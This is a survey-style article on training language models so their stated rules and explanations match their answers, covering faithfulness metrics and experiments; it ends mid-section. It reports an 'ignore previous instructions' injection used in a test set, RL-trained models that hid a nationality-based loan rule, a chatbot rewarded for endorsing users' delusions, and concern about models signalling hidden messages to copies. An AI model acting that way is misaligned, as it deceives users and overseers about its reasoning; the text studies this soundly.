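# Training language models so that stated rules match the answers they give

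## What it means for a stated rule to match a model's answers

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People can ask a model for the general rule behind an answer, but the rule often disagrees with the answers the model gives. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*. A model answers a question about sparrows and explains that all birds can fly. When asked whether penguins can fly, it answers "no". That answer is correct, but a user who knew only the model's false rule would have predicted "yes".

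Newer and larger models do this too. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which doing nothing kills four men and swerving kills four women. It chose to do nothing, citing a principle of not taking active measures, since the numbers were equal. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men, even though the same principle implies doing nothing in both cases.

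Several research groups have tried to train models to avoid this kind of mismatch. Chen and colleagues did so by building training data from questions like the one about penguins. Whether such training works depends a good deal on what counts as a match.

### Prediction, dependence and description

A stated rule is a general sentence or a set of numerical weights that a model gives as the basis for its answers, and that can be used to predict its answers to other inputs. Saying that the rule matches the answers can mean that it predicts them, that the answers depend on the rule's text, or that the rule describes the computation inside the model. People often confuse these claims, but each requires different evidence.

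Prediction is the easiest to measure. Agreement is the share of inputs on which the stated rule predicts the answer the model gives. If r(x) is the answer that the rule implies for input x, and f(x) is the model's answer, then over N inputs

agreement = (number of inputs with r(x) = f(x)) / N.

Rules in ordinary prose rarely imply an answer mechanically, so researchers usually hand the explanation to a simulator, a second model that reads it and predicts the first model's answer to another question. Chen and colleagues score the share of follow-up questions on which that prediction comes out right. Mayne and colleagues also subtract a baseline, because a decent simulator gets many answers right with no explanation at all. Their measure is

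normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A simulator whose accuracy rises from 70% to 79% has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, a gain of 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions and found average gains of 11% to 37% per model. The explanations therefore contain information about the models' behaviour. They contain slightly more than explanations by other models that gave the same answer, which hints at privileged access. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five simulators.

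An answer depends on a stated rule if editing the rule's text changes the answer to fit. High agreement between the two does not establish this, because a model can state a rule and reach its answer another way, even if the two match. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested for dependence directly by having twelve models write an intermediate structure, such as a grading checklist, before a final decision. They chose tasks in which a fixed calculation turns the structure into the decision. In chemistry grading, for example, the grade is the sum of the weights of the items marked true, so flipping an item implies exactly one new grade. They measured how often the decision followed from the model's own structure, and how often it did so both before and after an edit. The second share was lower by an average of about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four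 datasets.

The drop was larger where the model did not need the structure. On a task of predicting what a short program outputs, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model gave an output that followed from its own step-by-step trace 66% of the time, but passed both checks only 24% of the time. Somov and colleagues suggest that a model with stronger code reasoning can work out the output directly from the function and its input. Some of the failures may occur because adding up rubric scores without a tool is hard for a small model. When an external tool did the final calculation, the gap largely disappeared.

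A rule that the model writes after its answer cannot have caused that answer, though it may influence later answers in the same conversation. Such a rule is interesting if it describes what happened inside the model. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, call this "explanatory faithfulness" and use "causal faithfulness" for the dependence of an answer on the text before it. Other writers use "faithfulness" for either, which makes results hard to compare.

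### Faithfulness and plausibility

Much of the literature follows Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) in defining faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a component that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. Its explanations will be plausible but are not guaranteed to be faithful.

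They think the confusion is dangerous. A judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, may take the explanation for the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They also conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

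An explanation can also be useful without reflecting how a system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions.

Agreement is related to an older concept in Jacovi and Goldberg's survey, called fidelity. When an explanation can itself make decisions, as a decision tree or a list of rules can, its fidelity is how accurately it reproduces the model's decisions. Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires the extra assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the work they surveyed relies on this assumption, which they describe without endorsing.

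A stated rule can match a model's answers to a limited set of questions without being the rule the model uses. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes two altered copies of a model, one with the belief that Berlin is the capital of France and the other with the belief that London is. Both answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "No, because Berlin is" is faithful to only the first copy, but the "no" alone doesn't show which copy is answering. A further question about Berlin would distinguish them, so agreement over a wider range of inputs rules out some wrong explanations, though it is hard to say how wide the range has to be.

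Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as yes-or-no. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will diverge from the model on some inputs, and critics can always find them. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given task or region of inputs. For example, "all birds can fly" is a decent summary for sparrows and robins, and it is useful to know how unlike them a bird must be before the rule fails.

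### What faithfulness tests measure

Nobody can read a model's reasoning process directly, so most tests use only its inputs and outputs. One test inserts a word into the input and counts the explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the word. Another adds a suggested answer to the prompt and checks whether explanations that support that answer mention the suggestion.

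Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that these tests measure consistency among outputs rather than faithfulness. The tests compare the answer before the edit, the answer after it, and the words of the explanation, but they don't examine how the model computed any of these. Parcalabescu and Frank regard consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the processes that produce the answer and the explanation could differ, and might not even share parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Such a model could still give consistent outputs on every test. A failure is more informative than a pass, which is provisional because the next edit might expose a contradiction.

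A comparison on the same 11 open models and five tasks was meant to show how little the tests have in common. For LLaMA 2-7b on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. This range is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 65% comes from a test of explanations written after the answer and the 1% from a test of reasoning written before it, so the two need not agree. The results for GPT-2, an old and weak model, are stronger evidence. Its answers hardly reacted to edits of any kind, and on e-SNLI it scored either 0% or 100% on every test of its written-out reasoning.

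Zaman and Srivastava build pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful than the other, which Parcalabescu and Frank did not have. They create the pairs using altered models like the Berlin and London ones, and measure how often a metric gives the faithful explanation the higher score. All seven metrics they tested often did no better than chance. However, in the main experiments they altered the models by stating the new fact in the prompt, and wrote the explanations themselves, so the result assumes that the model reasons from the inserted fact.

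Parcalabescu and Frank propose an alternative, CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then scores how similar the two patterns are. This reflects the model's computation more closely than comparing outputs does. They still class it as a measure of consistency and leave measuring faithfulness as an unsolved problem.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) still follows the older practice. Its metric edits an explanation to support a different answer, and marks the original explanation as faithful if the model's answer then switches. This is a reasonable test of whether answers depend on the explanation, but it gives little evidence of whether the original explanation described how the model arrived at its original answer.

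### Two meanings of "self-consistency"

The term "self-consistency" has a second life in this field, and the two uses have almost nothing to do with each other. In Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, it is a way of getting better answers. The model writes out its reasoning for the same question many times, with some randomness, and the final answer is the one that comes up most often:

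final answer = the a that maximises the number of samples i with aᵢ = a.

Voting over 40 sampled answers per question raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The vote counts only the final answers, not the reasoning.

The other sense, which Parcalabescu and Frank have in mind, is whether a model behaves as it says it does. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) gives the example of a model that names certain words as important for its prediction. Without those words, the model should no longer be able to make that prediction.

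A model can give the same answer every time and still state a rule that contradicts it. In all of forty samples, for example, it might answer that penguins cannot fly and add that every bird can. "Agreement" is a safer word than "consistency" for the match between what a model states and what it answers, because "consistency" can also mean giving the same answer across samples.

### A schematic objective

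Training adjusts a model's parameters so as to lower a number called the loss. Most attempts to bring rules and answers together fit, more or less, the following pattern:

total loss = answer loss + a × rule loss + b × consistency loss

The answer loss compares the model's answers with the correct answers. The rule loss compares the stated rule with a supplied reference rule. The consistency loss compares the stated rule with the model's own answers, so it needs no outside reference. The weights a and b set how much the rule and consistency losses count.

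Few experiments minimise exactly this sum. Some set a or b to zero, some train on the terms in separate stages, and some have no explicit consistency loss but use training examples chosen so that it should fall. The sum is still useful as a schema for reading experiments, because it makes it easier to identify which things a given method compares. For example, a reference rule may describe how a person thinks the answer should be reached. Training a model to state that rule lowers the rule loss whether or not the model follows the rule when it answers.

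Three training methods recur. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model is trained further on example outputs and learns to reproduce them. A person or another program must write the examples in advance, and the model learns whatever rules and answers they contain.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Training makes the better output more likely relative to the worse one. This is useful when ranking two explanations is easier than writing an ideal one.

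Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model produce outputs during training, scores each with a reward (the negative of a loss), and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Cheah and colleagues argue that RL is a natural fit for explanations because whether an explanation is faithful depends on the particular model's decisions and how they change, so the right explanations can't be computed once and reused for other models or later stages of training.

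### Ten strings

A small example shows what the consistency loss can and cannot do. Its rule, "contains a digit", comes from a dataset of simple text-classification tasks in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024). The strings and the model's answers are made up.

| Strings | "Contains a digit" predicts | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
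| 7 lamp river; 4 stone cat; 9 cloud fish | True | True |
| lamp 3 river; green door 8 | True | False |
| river stone lamp; cat green door; cloud tree song; fish bread moon; paper tree moon | False | False |

The model's stated rule is "contains a digit", but it answers True only for strings that start with a digit. Under the rule, "lamp 3 river" and "green door 8" should both be True, but the model answers False, so the rule matches its answers on 8 out of 10 strings.

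Training could raise the score to 10 out of 10 by changing those two answers to True and leaving the rule alone. It could also leave the answers alone and correct the rule to "starts with a digit". Or the model could replace its general rule with a list that gives True for "7 lamp river", "4 stone cat" and "9 cloud fish", and False for anything else. Chen and colleagues saw the first two kinds of change, which are better fixes than the list, in their trained model. In one example it gave a more precise explanation, and in another it kept its explanation and changed its answers to related questions.

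The consistency loss is the same for all three repairs, because it depends only on whether the rule and the answers differ, and each repair makes them match. The right repair depends on the task. Suppose the answer loss and the consistency loss are each the fraction of strings with a mismatch, and the rule loss is 0 for the reference rule and 1 for anything else.

| Model | Consistency loss | Answer loss / rule loss if the correct rule is "contains a digit" | Answer loss / rule loss if the correct rule is "starts with a digit" |
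|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 0.2 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Two answers changed | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.2 / 1 |
| Rule corrected | 0 | 0.2 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Rule replaced by a list | 0 | 0.2 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

If the correct rule is "contains a digit", the answer loss is enough to favour changing the answers. If it is "starts with a digit", the answer loss rules out changing the answers but leaves the corrected rule and the list tied. Either the rule loss or new strings can separate them. For example, the model answers True for "2 bread moon", but the list predicts False. The training methods face the same ambiguity. An RL reward equal to agreement on these ten strings gives the list the maximum reward, while an SFT example favours the rule its author wrote and a DPO pair favours the rule its author preferred.

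A designer can also decide whether the rule or the answers change by holding the other fixed during training. If both can change, the outcome can be worse than the list. A model that answered False to everything and stated "no string counts" would also have a consistency loss of zero.

A model with all three losses at zero might still not be using the rule it states. Sherburn and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts strings perfectly by whether they contain the word "lizard". It could be using the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that never appears in the tests. They settle for a behavioural standard, which counts an explanation as faithful if it accurately describes the model's behaviour over a wide enough range of inputs, including unusual ones. They accept that a high score on this standard is necessary but not sufficient. The same problem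 affects the ten strings. None contains a punctuation mark, so a model that looked for any character other than a letter or a space would give the same ten answers as one that looked for digits.

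## Teaching a model to classify by a rule and then to state it

Checking whether a model can state the rule it follows requires knowing that rule, and usually nobody does. Sherburn and colleagues therefore chose simple rules themselves, trained GPT-3 (a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI introduced in 2020) to classify strings by them, and then asked it for the rule. They finished most of the work by June 2023, so the models are old, but newer ones have much the same trouble stating the rules they follow.

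### The rules and the attacks

Sherburn and colleagues' dataset, ArticulateRules, contains 29 rule functions. Most are templates with a gap for a word, such as "starts with the word W", which becomes a rule when W is replaced with "lizard". Some combine two conditions, such as "repeats the word W and contains a French word". Each string consists of five lower-case words or numbers, and its correct label is True or False. The model sees 32 labelled strings, one unlabelled string, and a note that the pattern is very simple and explainable in plain English. The researchers solved problems like these by hand and found that they needed 16 examples to work out all the rules.

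The labels on ordinary strings can fit more than one rule. If every string containing "dog" is True, the rule could be "contains 'dog'" or "contains 'dog' in any mix of capitals", and no lower-case string will distinguish the two. The dataset therefore includes 15 adversarial attacks, which are edits that make a string unlike the ordinary ones. One misspells "receive" as "recieve", another replaces "cat" with the Spanish "gato", and others change the capitals, put a space inside a word or add asterisks around it. The crudest replaces the whole string with an instruction to ignore previous instructions and label it True. Before any training, this attack succeeded against GPT-3 93% of the time, and the asterisks and the spaces each succeeded about two-thirds of the time.

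The researchers ask for the rule in two ways. In the multiple-choice task, the model picks between two rules, only one of which fits the labelled strings, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the freeform task, the model writes the rule in its own words, and GPT-4 judges whether its answer means the same as the correct rule. GPT-4's verdicts matched the researchers' own on about 95% of 78 answers they graded by hand.

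### Three rounds of training

Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 labelled more than 90% of ordinary strings correctly for only 5 of the 29 rules. Fine-tuning improved its accuracy significantly, while rewording the prompt, adding examples and having the model write out its reasoning made no significant difference.

Sherburn and colleagues first fine-tuned the model (SFT) on 300 problems with ordinary strings, after which it scored above 90% on 20 of the 29 rules. They continued with ten of these, because a model that mislabels ordinary strings can't have learned the rule. In the second round, they trained the model on 500 problems in which the final string had been altered by an attack. It then scored above 90% on all ten rules, for both ordinary and attacked strings. The intended rule now predicted the model's labels very well, so a model that could describe its own behaviour should have been able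 to state the rule.

The model gave no correct explanations in 200 freeform attempts. In the third round, Sherburn and colleagues therefore trained it on correct explanations, again with 500 examples. They made a separate copy of the model for each rule, trained it on explanations of the other nine, and tested it on the one left out, so that a copy couldn't pass by repeating a memorised sentence. Accuracy stayed at 0% for seven of the ten rules and rose above 15% for only one.

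The researchers trained other copies of the model on multiple-choice explanations, leaving out two rules at a time because a copy might have found the answer by elimination if only one rule were unfamiliar.

| Rule | Correct labels: ordinary / attacked strings | Multiple choice: before → after explanation training | Freeform after explanation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains W and W′ in sorted order | 97% / 97% | 81% → 50% | 40% |
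| Contains W and a digit | 100% / 97% | 68% → 76% | 15% |
| Contains W | 100% / 100% | 60% → 95% | 5% |
| Contains W at least k times | 97% / 97% | 77% → 97% | 0% |
| Contains W and W′ | 100% / 93% | 84% → 95% | 0% |
| Repeats W and contains W′ | 97% / 97% | 65% → 86% | 0% |
| Does not contain W | 100% / 100% | 17% → 92% | 0% |
| Starts with W | 100% / 100% | 32% → 74% | 0% |
| Does not start with W | 100% / 100% | 8% → 73% | 0% |
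| Ends with W | 100% / 92% | 44% → 57% | 0% |

The multiple-choice training raised the average over the ten rules from 54% to 79%, and the number of rules above chance from six to nine. Before training, GPT-3 chose the wrong option for "does not start with W" more than nine times in ten, although random guessing would get about half right. Sherburn and colleagues warn that a model might choose whichever option most resembles the strings. Doing so could produce scores well below chance on some rules and well above it on others, even if the model had not identified any rule.

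They tried several ways to improve the freeform answers. More varied wording of the correct explanations raised accuracy on "contains W", probably the easiest rule, from 5% to 15%, or from one correct answer in twenty to three. Worked examples of the reasoning left it at 5%. They concede that they may not have tried hard enough, and that 500 examples drawn from so few rules offer little variety.

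In terms of the schematic objective, the third round minimised a rule loss. The reference sentences described the model's labels well only because the first two rounds had already made the labels match them.

### Right word, wrong rule

After explanation training, GPT-3's wrong answers were often close to the correct rule. For "contains the word 'broke'", it wrote that "broke" was in position 4 and not capitalised. For "contains the word 'throw' at least 3 times", it wrote that the string repeats "throw" and contains "throw". For strings that do not contain "suffix", it wrote nearly the opposite, that they contain "suffix" and a word starting with "s". For strings starting with "oh", it wrote that they contain "oh" and "less" in alphabetical order. The last part apparently came from another rule in its training data.

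In each case the model found the word that mattered but misstated what the rule required of it. This helps reconcile the result with a more positive one. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that gains from explanation training can carry over to new classification tasks and new styles of explanation. In one example, Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, learned to explain its sentiment judgements by picking out words such as "love" and "bad". On news topics, which it hadn't trained on, it picked out words such as "Iraq" and "Stocks". But GPT-3 could often name the influential words already, and stating how those words decide the label is harder.

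Whether a model can state the rule it classifies by also depends on the model. Sherburn and colleagues ran a version of the experiment without training, using a prompt with 64 labelled strings, half of them attacked. They scored each model on the three rules it classified best. GPT-3 stated the rule correctly 7% of the time and GPT-4 72%. GPT-4 also got every multiple-choice question right, while GPT-3 and three smaller models did no better than chance. The comparison is loose because the three rules could differ between models, but the choice of rules is unlikely to explain a gap of 65 points. GPT-4 had also been trained to follow instructions, which Sherburn and colleagues think explains part of its lead.

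I would be wrong to read the 72% as self-knowledge, however.

The prompt contains the labelled strings in both this version and the fine-tuning one, so a model can work out the rule from them as a person would, without any access to how it assigns labels. Sherburn and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish a model that introspects from one that writes the most likely continuation of the text.

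### When several rules fit the same answers

A wrong statement is also hard to interpret, because it counts against the model only if the model follows the intended rule. To test this, Sherburn and colleagues left one attack out of the second round and then used it on the trained model. Accuracy on the omitted attack was at least 90% for all ten rules when it was the instruction attack, for six when it was the spaces, and for three when it was the asterisks. For "contains W", the model trained without asterisks labelled only 70% of the strings with asterisks correctly. Its working rule was therefore slightly different from "contains W" until training on asterisks corrected it, and a sixteenth kind of edit may well reveal another difference.

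Sherburn and colleagues read hundreds of GPT-3's freeform answers by hand and found none that accurately described an alternative rule the model was using. Their behavioural standard would have counted such an answer as correct. Every answer they read gave either the intended rule or one that contradicted the labelled strings in the prompt.

It is still unclear what GPT-3 was doing. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) describes two possibilities for models that learn logical rules from examples about as well as people do. Such a model might compute a complicated function that gives the right labels without using anything like "and" or "or". It might also use a logical rule that it can't put into words, as people sometimes do. Sherburn and colleagues suggest a version of the first possibility for GPT-3, though they did not test it. Fine-tuning may have added little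 more than a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the network's final internal values and answers True if the total is high enough. If so, the model would have no rule in the form of a sentence to report.

Recent work finds that models with no special training for the task sometimes predict correctly but state a wrong rule. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) tested a model on 20 small datasets of points with two features each, asking for both its predictions and the rule behind them. The researchers then plotted the boundary that each rule implied. The predictions and the rule both fitted the data in 6 cases. In 4 others the predictions largely fitted but the rule did not, and in the remaining 10 neither did. These results compare the predictions and rules with the data, so a rule in the last group could still have matched the model's mistaken predictions.

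Grading stated rules gets harder as the rules get more complex. GPT-4 can tell whether two sentences about the word "oh" mean the same thing. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), researchers classified by hand the rules that people and models gave for a set of visual puzzles, including rules that were "shortcuts", and knew of no algorithm that could do this. A training method needs many thousands of such judgements, so it will probably have to score rules by what they predict.

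### Newer models and invented games

The closest recent successor to the GPT-3 experiment is *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by Emil Ryd and collaborators. They fine-tuned two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8b and OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, to answer without writing out any reasoning first. Then they asked the models to explain their answers and state the rules of the task.

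The first of the four tasks, sorting a list of numbers in increasing order, was the easy control. The second was a lookup task in which one table matched Greek letters to numbers and another matched numbers to colours. The model received two letters and had to subtract the smaller of their numbers from the larger to find the right colour, but the instructions never mentioned subtraction. Every example used new tables, so the model could not memorise the answers. The third task was Hot Square Capture, an invented game on a four-by-four board in which a piece can capture only when it moves from certain "hot" squares. The fourth was chess puzzles.

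Accuracy rose on all four tasks, but the explanations did not improve as much. On chess and Hot Square Capture, the models played better but did not get better at justifying their moves or stating the rules. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was given the true rules and graded all of these explanations except the statements of the rules of chess. The trained models made up rules, such as that a move is valid if the square between the two pieces is hot. They stated the rule with some success only on sorting, and even then they sometimes wrongly claimed to have sorted alphabetically.

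Ryd and his collaborators doubt that the success on sorting means much, since increasing order is the obvious guess. They had already been misled by a variant of the lookup task that used addition. The trained model often stated the addition rule correctly, but they then found that the model had guessed it about as often before training. ArticulateRules does not compare its freeform scores with the model's scores before training, and any claim that training taught a model to report a rule needs that comparison.

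The negative results have weaknesses too. Hot Square Capture has only 480 positions, so a model might memorise good moves without learning the rule about hot squares. The training was also so narrow that models that could sort a list had trouble inserting a number into a sorted one. Long training on chess damaged the models' ability to explain anything about chess, so a bad explanation of a move may reflect that damage rather than a specific failure of self-report. Both models are also small by 2026 standards. The post cites other work in which models could report the numerical weights they had learned to give different factors in house prices, so models don't always fail at this kind of self-report.

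### Nothing rewarded the statement

One commenter on the post found the results unsurprising, because nothing in the training rewarded a model more for writing that it knew the rules. The commenter had earlier written *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, which argues that much of the reasoning models write is left over from training and plays no part in reaching the answer.

This applies most directly to another experiment in the post, in which Ryd and his collaborators used RL to train both models on Hot Square Capture, letting them write freely before each move. They expected coherent reasoning to emerge. Both models learned to play, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent or illegible. Before training, both had correctly answered that they didn't know the game. Afterwards, Llama stated wrong rules, and gpt-oss-20b still answered that it didn't know any.

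An earlier experiment on loan applications shows that a model can earn full reward without naming its rule. *Do models say what they learn?* used RL to train Qwen-2.5-7B, a small chat model, to approve every Canadian applicant and reject every American. The reward depended on the response's format and whether the decision was correct. On 2,000 new applications, the decisions followed nationality about 99.5% of the time, but the model never gave nationality as a reason. It called a $1,090 shortfall a minor concern for a Canadian and a sign of high risk for an otherwise identical American.

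The written reasoning also affected the decisions. When the researchers kept it fixed and switched the nationality in the prompt, about 85% of decisions stayed the same, so the decisions mostly depended on text that did not contain the rule. The researchers call the work preliminary and note that a chat model may tend not to cite nationality in a loan decision. They add that RL can hardly reinforce a kind of statement that the model never produces.

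### Rewarding rules that another model can use

If the trouble is that nothing rewards the statement, one remedy is to reward it. Stanislav Krym, another commenter on Ryd's post, proposed training a model to write reasoning that leads an untrained model to the same answer. Caleb Biddulph replied that the trained model could cheat by writing "I will output X", where X is the answer. His solution was to have it write one fixed prompt for all questions, before seeing any of them. If s is that set of rules, f(x) the trained model's answer to question x, and u(x, s) the untrained model's answer after reading s, the reward over N questions would be something like

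reward(s) = (number of questions with u(x, s) = f(x)) / N.

The score measures how often the untrained model matches the trained model's answers when it applies the stated rule. Given what happened with addition, it would make sense to compare this score with the score for rules the untrained model guesses for itself. Krym also worried that a model might pass hidden signals to a copy of itself, and suggested using a different model as the reader. A reader might also understand a correct rule but fail to apply it, which would lower the score of a good statement.

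A high reward, like any high agreement score, would not show that the trained model uses the rules. A model that had memorised all 480 positions of Hot Square Capture would earn the same reward for stating the rules as a model that computed its moves from them.

Parts of the proposal already exist. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) includes prompts that ask a model to describe its upcoming response in a way that, "if used as an instruction, would cause the behavior". Biddulph and Carroll go further in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* by leaving the model's parameters unchanged, so whatever the system learns has to go into the prompt. A second model reads a batch of answers with their rewards and rewrites the instructions, and the process repeats, keeping the best versions.

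They tried this on tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. One task rewarded a chatbot for endorsing the delusions of users who trusted AI uncritically and for correcting everyone else. The resulting prompt stated this policy in plain English, whereas a model trained on the same task by RL very rarely mentioned users' trust in AI when it reasoned. However, in two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as RL. A prompt can also produce a behavior without describing it. For example, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the chatbot endorse users' beliefs.

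Ryd objected that this finds a rule that produces the behaviour without asking the trained model to report anything. Biddulph and Carroll did use examples from an RL-trained model to guide the rewriting, which improved the prompts, but they left it to later work to train that model to explain itself. Biddulph would like someone to combine the two approaches by teaching a model various tasks and then teaching it to prompt an untrained copy to do them.

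Ryd worries that the combined scheme may never get started, because RL has nothing to reinforce if the model never states a correct rule. This would have been a problem for GPT-3, which gave no correct answers in 200 attempts. GPT-4, which was correct 72% of the time, would have given RL plenty of correct answers to reinforce for rules about words in a string. On Hot Square Capture, however, gpt-oss-20b would start out denying that it knows the game.

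## Training answers and rationales with one objective

RL cannot reinforce a correct explanation that a model never gives. Supervised training avoids this problem by supplying the explanations. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) added human-written explanations to the labels of a large dataset and trained networks to produce both. Those networks were tiny by today's standards, but the method is still used. Its main weakness is still that learning to produce both outputs does not make either depend on the other.

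### Explanations as a second label

The underlying dataset, SNLI, contains 570,000 pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The rationale is that holding a stick implies using hands. More than 6,000 crowd workers highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote rationales like this one. Camburu and colleagues graded a sample by hand and estimated an error rate of about 10%. They also collected new rationales for the 11% that only filled in a template, such as "just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]".

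The network learns from both kinds of human output through a weighted sum:

total loss = α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

Each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the human's label or explanation, so it is small when that probability is high. The explanation loss is summed over every word of the explanation, so without a weight it would outweigh the label loss. Camburu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy. The combined loss includes the answer loss and rule loss from the schematic objective, but no consistency loss.

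### Which output comes first

A model can answer first, explain first, or do both in parallel. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses this grouping. The order matters because an output can influence only what comes after it.

Camburu and colleagues tried the first two orders. In the answer-first version, a classifier picks the label, which becomes the first word of the explanation. In the explain-first version, one network writes an explanation, and a separate network reads only that explanation and picks the label. The researchers judged the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand.

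| Arrangement | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.0% | none given |
| Answer first | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explain first | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explain first, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

The answer-first network learned to give explanations without losing accuracy, but most of them were wrong, even for the pairs it labelled correctly. Explaining first improved the explanations but lowered accuracy by about two points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers selected the answer-first network for its labels and the others for their explanations. Attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw on individual input words, also accounts for about half of the largest improvement in explanations.

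*Explain Yourself!* (2019) calls explaining first "reasoning" and answering first "rationalization". "Reasoning" may be too generous a name, because although the label depends on the explanation, the explanation may do little more than reveal the label. A network that saw only the human-written explanations picked the right label 97% of the time. Explanations of neutral pairs often follow a "doesn't mean" pattern, so the network that predicts the label could be inferring it from the pattern. The network that writes the explanation could have arrived at "neutral" for any reason before writing such a sentence.

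In the parallel arrangement, the label and the rationale share only the input and the model's parameters, so neither output can influence the other. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) trains a small model on rationales from a larger one, a practice called distillation. A marker at the start of the input selects whether the small model produces the label or the rationale, and the loss is the label loss plus λ times the rationale loss. A user who wants only the label doesn't have to wait for a rationale.

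### How both losses can fall separately

If a model learned to produce both answers and explanations perfectly, the two would match on the training examples, because the people who wrote the explanations knew the labels. However, the summed loss has no term that compares the two outputs, so the model can learn each in whatever way is easiest.

A network can often predict labels from a few telltale words. Camburu and colleagues trained one that saw only the second sentence of each pair, and it got 66 of the first 100 labels right, because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. When they trained a similar network to write explanations, it got about 7 of 100 right. A network trained on both tasks could therefore take its labels from these words and its explanations from somewhere else.

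A network can also take shortcuts when it writes explanations. In one test pair, the premise described three young men in hoods facing the camera, and the hypothesis was that they were posing for a picture. The answer-first network wrongly chose "neutral" and wrote that being in the middle of a street doesn't mean they are posing. An explanation of the form "X doesn't mean Y" could justify "neutral" for almost any pair.

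On unfamiliar text, a network can choose the right label without giving a correct explanation. On MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied kinds of writing, the answer-first network chose the right label 57% of the time, well above the one-third expected from guessing. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of its explanations and found that only about 2% of those given with a correct label were correct.

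A model can also learn to apply a rule correctly in its explanations without using it in its direct answers. In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) fine-tuned five open language models to imitate a random decision tree, which sorts pairs of numbers into two classes through a chain of comparisons. The training data mixed bare answers with explanations that went through the comparisons. The models' explanations ended in the correct class at least 97.5% of the time, but their direct answers were right only about half the time, no better than guessing, and agreed with the explanations about half the time.

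Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) report more encouraging results in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. They tested whether joint models based on T5, a Google text model, produced labels and rationales that were about equally robust, and whether the same parts of the input mattered to both. The models did well on both tests. However, the researchers treat such an association only as a necessary condition for faithfulness, so these results don't prove that the rationales are faithful.

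An obvious fix is to add a third loss that compares the two outputs. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2024) does this for the parallel arrangement. For each word in the vocabulary, its loss takes the highest probability the word receives anywhere in the label output and the highest it receives anywhere in the rationale output, then penalises the mismatch between them. This makes the two outputs favour similar words, but a rationale could contain the label's words and still contradict the label.

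### SCOTT: following a rationale to the wrong answer

In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to tie the answer to the rationale through the training examples. The name stands for "self-consistent chain-of-thought distillation", where "self-consistent" means that the rationale matches its answer. A small student model learns from a larger teacher to write a rationale and then an answer.

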